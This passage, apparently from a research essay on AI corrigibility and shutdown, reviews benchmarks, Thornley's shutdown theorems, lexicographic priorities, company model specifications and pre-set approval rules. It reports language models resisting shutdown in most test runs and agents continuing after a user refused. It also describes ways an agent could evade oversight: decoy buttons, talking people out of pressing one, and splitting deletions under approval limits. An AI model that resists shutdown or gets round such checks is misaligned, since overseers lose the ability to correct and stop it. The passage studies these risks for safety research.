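The test of restraint after a refusal comes closest to the off-switch game. The user rejects a proposal, but nothing prevents the agent from continuing. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, stopped after 83% of refusals. Only one of Claude's 20 failures involved continuing after a refusal. These rates probably rest on few cases, because they count only tasks in which the user refused, but they show that an agent can ask for permission and then disregard the answer.

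### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes an agent should abstain from answering because nobody can supply the missing information or because the question rests on a mistake. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length made abstention worse by 24% on average, and it got worse even in mathematics and science, the main focus of that training.

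The benchmark measures whether a model declines to give a definite answer, so it can't show whether asking the user a question would have led to a better one. A wrong answer alone also doesn't show whether the model noticed the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain. If so, some models that seem to miss the problem actually notice it and guess anyway. But models don't always use the information a probe can find in them, so the internal difference may not affect their answers.

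These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models abstain. The effect of reasoning training is more likely to last, because developers still reward models mainly for reaching correct answers.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

In every test so far, researchers created the gap and, in most cases, simulated the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to Anthropic's summary, as reposted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals.

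Only some of these stops concern the goal. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to collect diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to obtain credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those may be cases where the agent should have asked.

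New users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users more often let it work without approving each step. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and intervening. Agents may need correcting more often than these rates suggest, because users can only interrupt a mistake they notice, and agents make many choices without mentioning them. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test from real coding sessions in which users objected to something the agent had already decided. In one example, an agent's cleanup risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

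Anthropic's model, Claude, classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. Anthropic compared Claude's classifications with internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading the sessions. Nobody outside the company has checked the results. The data cover one product, used overwhelmingly for programming, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data therefore establish that a deployed agent often asks, but not that it does so at the right times.

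### What conduct leaves open

Some models in tests have not complied with instructions to shut down. Very different states could produce this behavior, so it does not by itself show that the models were too sure of their goals. A system may be certain of the wrong goal, like Carey's robot with the sign error. It may be uncertain of its goal and expect to learn more by continuing, as in the problem of fully updated deference. It may take the instruction for a mistake, or fail to see that it applies. Training may also have rewarded finished tasks so consistently that no credence the system has about its goal affects whether it continues.

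Even an ideal agent's behavior would not reveal its credence. If each question takes time worth 1 to an owner who never errs, the shared-drive assistant stops asking once its credence that she wants the files gone is above 0.975. If that time is worth 4, the threshold is 0.9. An observer who sees only that the assistant didn't ask can't tell whether its credence was 0.98 and the time was worth 1, or its credence was 0.91 and the time was worth 4. A maxmin assistant whose priors run from 0.91 to 0.99 would also delete the files if the time were worth 4.

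Asking is just as hard to interpret. The strong prompt in *Ambig-SWE* cut Claude Sonnet 3.5's misses from 81% to 10%, though the prompt didn't say what any particular report left out. A system with credences about the task could respond this way if it took the prompt as a sign that questions were welcome, but so could a system that had merely learned to ask when told to.

Comparing behaviour under the same prompt is more informative. When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 82% of the summaries and 3% of the full reports, so whether it asked depended on something in the reports. But the summaries were much shorter, and a habit of asking about short reports would produce a similar pattern.

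Edwards and Schuster seem to have become more careful on this point. In the March 2026 abstract of *Ask or Assume?*, they attribute "well-calibrated uncertainty" to their system. In what appears to be a later version, they claim only "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior", which is closer to what they observed.

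## Grounds for deferring that do not rest on reported uncertainty

A rule such as "defer when unsure" is hard to enforce because neither an agent's reports nor its behaviour reliably shows how unsure it is of its goal. Designers can instead give the agent preferences that leave it no reason to resist being stopped, ask it to defer on the grounds that people can't yet check its values, or decide in advance which of its actions need approval.

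### Why a useful agent cares about its shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this combination is hard to achieve.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. Suppose the probability that someone presses the button is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent the pressing, and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. If staying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, these options are worth 5, 9 and 1, so the agent tries to prevent the pressing. If it preferred shutting down, it would try to cause it. The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise expected utility, provided that their preferences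 are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. These agents must also think at least one step ahead, prefer a higher chance of an outcome they like better, and be indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes they value equally. They must not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

This result would not apply to an agent that had no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are complete. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It prefers more facts to fewer when comparing two short runs or two long runs. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. With zero to five facts in each kind of run, there are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, and the agent can be indifferent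 in at most six of them. In the rest, it has a reason to influence the button.

According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. The time and other resources that tampering usually takes may therefore not deter a patient agent. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101.

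Designers could train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block it. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak to stop an agent that finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

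In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem leaves out requests. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe.

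This objection is fair against anyone who uses the theorem to show that catastrophe is likely. It is less reassuring to a designer who wants a safeguard in case the agent's goal is wrong, because it relies on the same kind of learning as the off-switch game. Carey's robot with the sign error learned exactly what the human wanted and did the opposite. An agent may also be able to act before anyone makes a request, for example by hiding whatever would have prompted the request.

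### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. The fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four in a short life, and nine to seven in a long one. But it would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many facts either contained.

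Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent with no preference between lengths should therefore pick one at random and then do the best it can within that length.

With some further conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down. The following example comes from a test in which a language model summarises a legal case and receives a score from 0 to 10.

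| Option | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | Score 3 (65% chance) | Score 9 (35% chance) | 5.10 |
| Spend time delaying shutdown | Score 1 (25% chance) | Score 7 (75% chance) | 5.50 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would delay shutdown, but Thornley's agent would not, because delaying lowers the score by 2 at either length.

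This result does not require the agent to have the right goal or to be unsure of its goal. An agent that wanted only paperclips, and was certain of that goal, would still have no reason to give up anything to keep running longer. Thornley therefore presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to align the agent fully or to make it dislike resisting shutdown. He thinks it is easier to train than either of these, because the condition is simple and doesn't refer to human wishes.

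The protection works only if tampering has some downside for the agent. If delaying shutdown had none, the agent would be neutral between delaying it and not, and might delay it by chance. The proposal also gives the agent no reason to ask before acting. A paperclip-making agent with these preferences would let people switch it off, but they would first have to notice what it was doing.

An agent with incomplete preferences can also end up paying, over a series of trades, for something it could have had for free. It might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it, as resolute agents do. Whether that is fully rational matters less for AI agents than for people, because designers only need the agent to behave this way.

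In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train such agents by lowering the reward each time an agent repeats a length it has already chosen in a series of identical tasks. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. They trained four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters this way. On a scale where 1 means an even chance of each length, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on new tasks, compared with 0.06 or less after training with an ordinary reward. The models trained with the new method almost always picked the better piece of work for the length they chose.

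The models had not been trained on choices like the one in the table, where they could pay to change the chance of an early shutdown. They paid less often than the ordinarily trained models, by 5 to 20 percentage points overall and by 17 to 27 points when paying brought only a small gain. Cullen and colleagues reran these experiments for an October 2026 update, after finding that the order of the options partly explained some of their earlier results. It is encouraging that the training carried over to a new kind of choice, but the models were picking from written options and had no real off switch to tamper with. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown test, which could make such experiments more like ordinary work.

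Thorstad argues that the proposal imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. An agent that could produce work scoring 5 in a short run or 9 in a long one would average 7 if it chose each equally often. Raising the 9 to 900 would not make it choose the long run more often. The loss is smaller where the agent has no control over its running time. How much performance to give up depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that it would resist is still limited.

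### Putting shutdown ahead of everything else

Benavoli and colleagues, in their later paper, treat shutdown as part of the human's preferences. They first assume that how much she cares about her shutdown instruction doesn't depend on the task, and vice versa. The utility of an outcome is then the value of following the instruction plus the value of the task. If following the instruction adds 1,000, a robot will evade shutdown for any task worth more than 1,000, and a larger value only raises that threshold.

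The difficulty comes from the Archimedean property, under which enough of a smaller good always outweighs a larger one. Benavoli and colleagues drop it and use a lexicographic utility. With this utility, the robot first compares outcomes by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the value of the task only to break ties. It therefore shuts down when told to, however valuable its task, and stays on when told to stay on. Benavoli and colleagues admit that this ordering would be hard for a robot to learn from preference data, so designers would probably have to build it in.

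Absolute priorities have a well-known problem with risk. A rule that put avoiding deaths ahead of everything else would forbid driving, because every trip carries some chance of killing someone. A rule that put obeying shutdown instructions first is less exposed to this problem, because the human either gives the instruction or doesn't, and a robot that has received it can usually comply with near certainty.

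Even so, models have not always treated shutdown instructions as clear. Thorstad describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Benavoli and colleagues point to Schlatter's finding that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. A lexical rule would determine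 which instruction takes priority, but the model would still have to recognise that instruction.

Clarity also doesn't remove the problem of small probabilities. When outcomes are uncertain, a lexicographic agent compares how likely it is to follow the instruction under each option before it considers anything else. Suppose the shared-drive assistant has a one in a million chance of missing a shutdown message, and checking its connection would make that one in two million. It will check before it clears any files, however valuable that work is. If each further check would halve the chance again, it may keep checking and never start work.

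A large finite penalty avoids this. If missing the message is scored at −1,000,000, the first check is worth only 0.5, so the assistant will skip it when the delay would lose more than that. But a task worth more than a million would again justify evading shutdown. Designers could instead tell the assistant to ignore probabilities below one in a million, but ten thousand actions that each carry a risk just under that limit could add up to a risk of about 1%.

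The better repair seems to be to apply the priority to actions instead of probabilities. The assistant would rule out any action that it knows disobeys an instruction it has received, and choose among the rest by their value, which would let it get on with its work. However, the rule would no longer require it to keep the off switch working before anyone uses it. Obedience alone also doesn't stop the assistant from influencing the instruction. It can obey equally well whether the owner says "stay on" or "shut down", so the value of the task gives it a reason to talk her out of shutting it down. Forbidding such influence as well would again raise Thornley's question of what counts as tampering.

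### When people cannot check the agent's values

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a 2026 document describing the character and conduct the company wants from its models, gives a different reason to defer, which is the overseers' uncertainty about the model. Training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it, and people can't yet verify whether a model's values and judgement are good enough to trust. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to put a very high priority on being "broadly safe", which chiefly means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. It wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

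Suppose there are 100 models that overseers can't tell apart, each equally confident that it should evade a correction. Ninety-five are right, and each would do 10 units of good by evading. The other five are wrong, and each would do 1,000 units of harm. If they all evaded, they would do 950 units of good and 5,000 of harm, so the overseers should want every model to accept correction, even though most have good values and some may know it. If each mistaken model would do only 100 units of harm, the total harm would be 500, and letting them all evade would do more good than harm. The argument therefore works only if evading does much more harm when a model is wrong than good when it is right. This is plausible, since a model that escapes with the wrong goal may be impossible to stop later.

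A model that knows it is right may still see no reason to give up its 10. Anthropic's answer is that people don't have the model's evidence, and that it should be a system they can trust on the evidence they do have. This may persuade a model that cares about those people. It gives no reason to a model that doesn't, and the policy is meant to guard against that kind of model. Whether such a model defers depends entirely on whether training has instilled the priority, so Thornley's worries about aversions that are too narrow or too weak apply here too.

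Under the constitution, Claude may disagree openly and refuse to help with something it finds seriously wrong. But it should not act against a correction, including by lying, sabotaging the work or trying to escape to get its way.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, relies more on authority. It sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's instructions outrank developers', and developers' outrank users'. It says models should not adopt goals beyond those their instructions call for, or pursue goals such as self-preservation and evading shutdown for their own sake. Both companies want a model to accept being stopped even when it is confident. But Anthropic's argument weakens as people get better at checking a model's values, and the company expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows. OpenAI's ranking of instructions does not by itself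 depend on such checks.

### Approval rules fixed in advance

An overseer can also decide, before the agent starts, which actions need approval. The rule may depend on how hard an action is to reverse, how much is at stake, or what type of action it is, and it applies however sure the agent is. The owner of the shared drive might let her assistant move files freely but require approval for permanent deletion, for any payment above a limit, and for every message to a client.

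Reversibility is a useful test because it reduces the harm from a mistake about the goal. On the shared drive, deleting the files had an expected value as low as −10 because a wrong deletion was worth −40. Suppose the files stay recoverable for 30 days, and a wrong deletion followed by a restore is worth −2. With credences from 0.6 to 0.95, as before, deleting is then worth between 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4. It beats doing nothing under every prior, and asking first would raise the lower expectation by only 0.8, before subtracting the value of the owner's time. The assistant can therefore delete the files without settling on a single credence.

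Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this approach for an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save her. If she only reviewed overall patterns occasionally, she might discover a breach of confidence after the damage was done. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, let the agent work within them, and revise them after inspecting what it did.

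The conditions that Baum and colleagues mention include tripwires, planned hand-offs and uncertainty thresholds. An uncertainty threshold still depends on the agent's unreliable self-reports, so an agent that is confidently wrong will never reach it. A tripwire on the deletion command avoids this problem, and works best if separate software holds the command until the owner approves it, since an agent that classifies its own actions could label a deletion as routine tidying. Carey recommended the same kind of separation for shutdown.

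Fixed rules also fail, because someone has to foresee which actions are dangerous, and Baum and colleagues warn that many small actions can together do serious harm. If an assistant needs approval to delete more than 100 files, it could delete 90 a day for a month without asking. A limit on the monthly total would catch this, but not a series of harmless-looking emails that together reveal a secret.

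### Delay, tired reviewers and bad instructions

Approval takes time, and, as with Alice at the airport, waiting can be the worst option. If the assistant finds that an intruder is copying the firm's files, it shouldn't wait until Monday to cut the connection. The owner can permit a few reversible emergency steps in advance, such as disconnecting the drive, and require the assistant to report them at once. The rule must also cover requests for approval that nobody answers. Going ahead after an hour's silence would treat the owner's absence as consent, so it suits only actions that she can undo.

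Reviewers also get tired. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts during long monitoring and that anomalies come to look familiar, so asking for more approvals can make oversight worse. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, four of them harmful. A reviewer who has to approve all 400 might catch 30% of the harmful ones, letting 2.8 through a day on average. If a rule sent her only the 40 actions it rated riskiest, including three of the harmful ones, she might catch 90% of those three. An average of 1.3 harmful actions a day would then get through, including the one the rule missed.

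Requiring approval doesn't help if the overseer gives a bad instruction. The owner may approve the deletion of records that the law requires her to keep, or someone who has stolen her password may approve it. An instruction to stop deserves more deference than an instruction to act, because obeying a mistaken stop usually loses only the value of the work, while obeying a mistaken order to delete can do lasting harm. An assistant can therefore comply with every authorised request to stop and still decline some orders to act, as Anthropic's constitution allows. For the most damaging actions, the firm can require a second person's approval.

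Stopping can also cause harm. An assistant that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and an attacker who can issue shutdown instructions can disable a system that people depend on. Designers can reduce these risks by checking who sent the instruction and by giving the assistant a short, fixed procedure for reaching a safe state. The assistant should not decide how long that procedure takes, because it could then delay stopping indefinitely.
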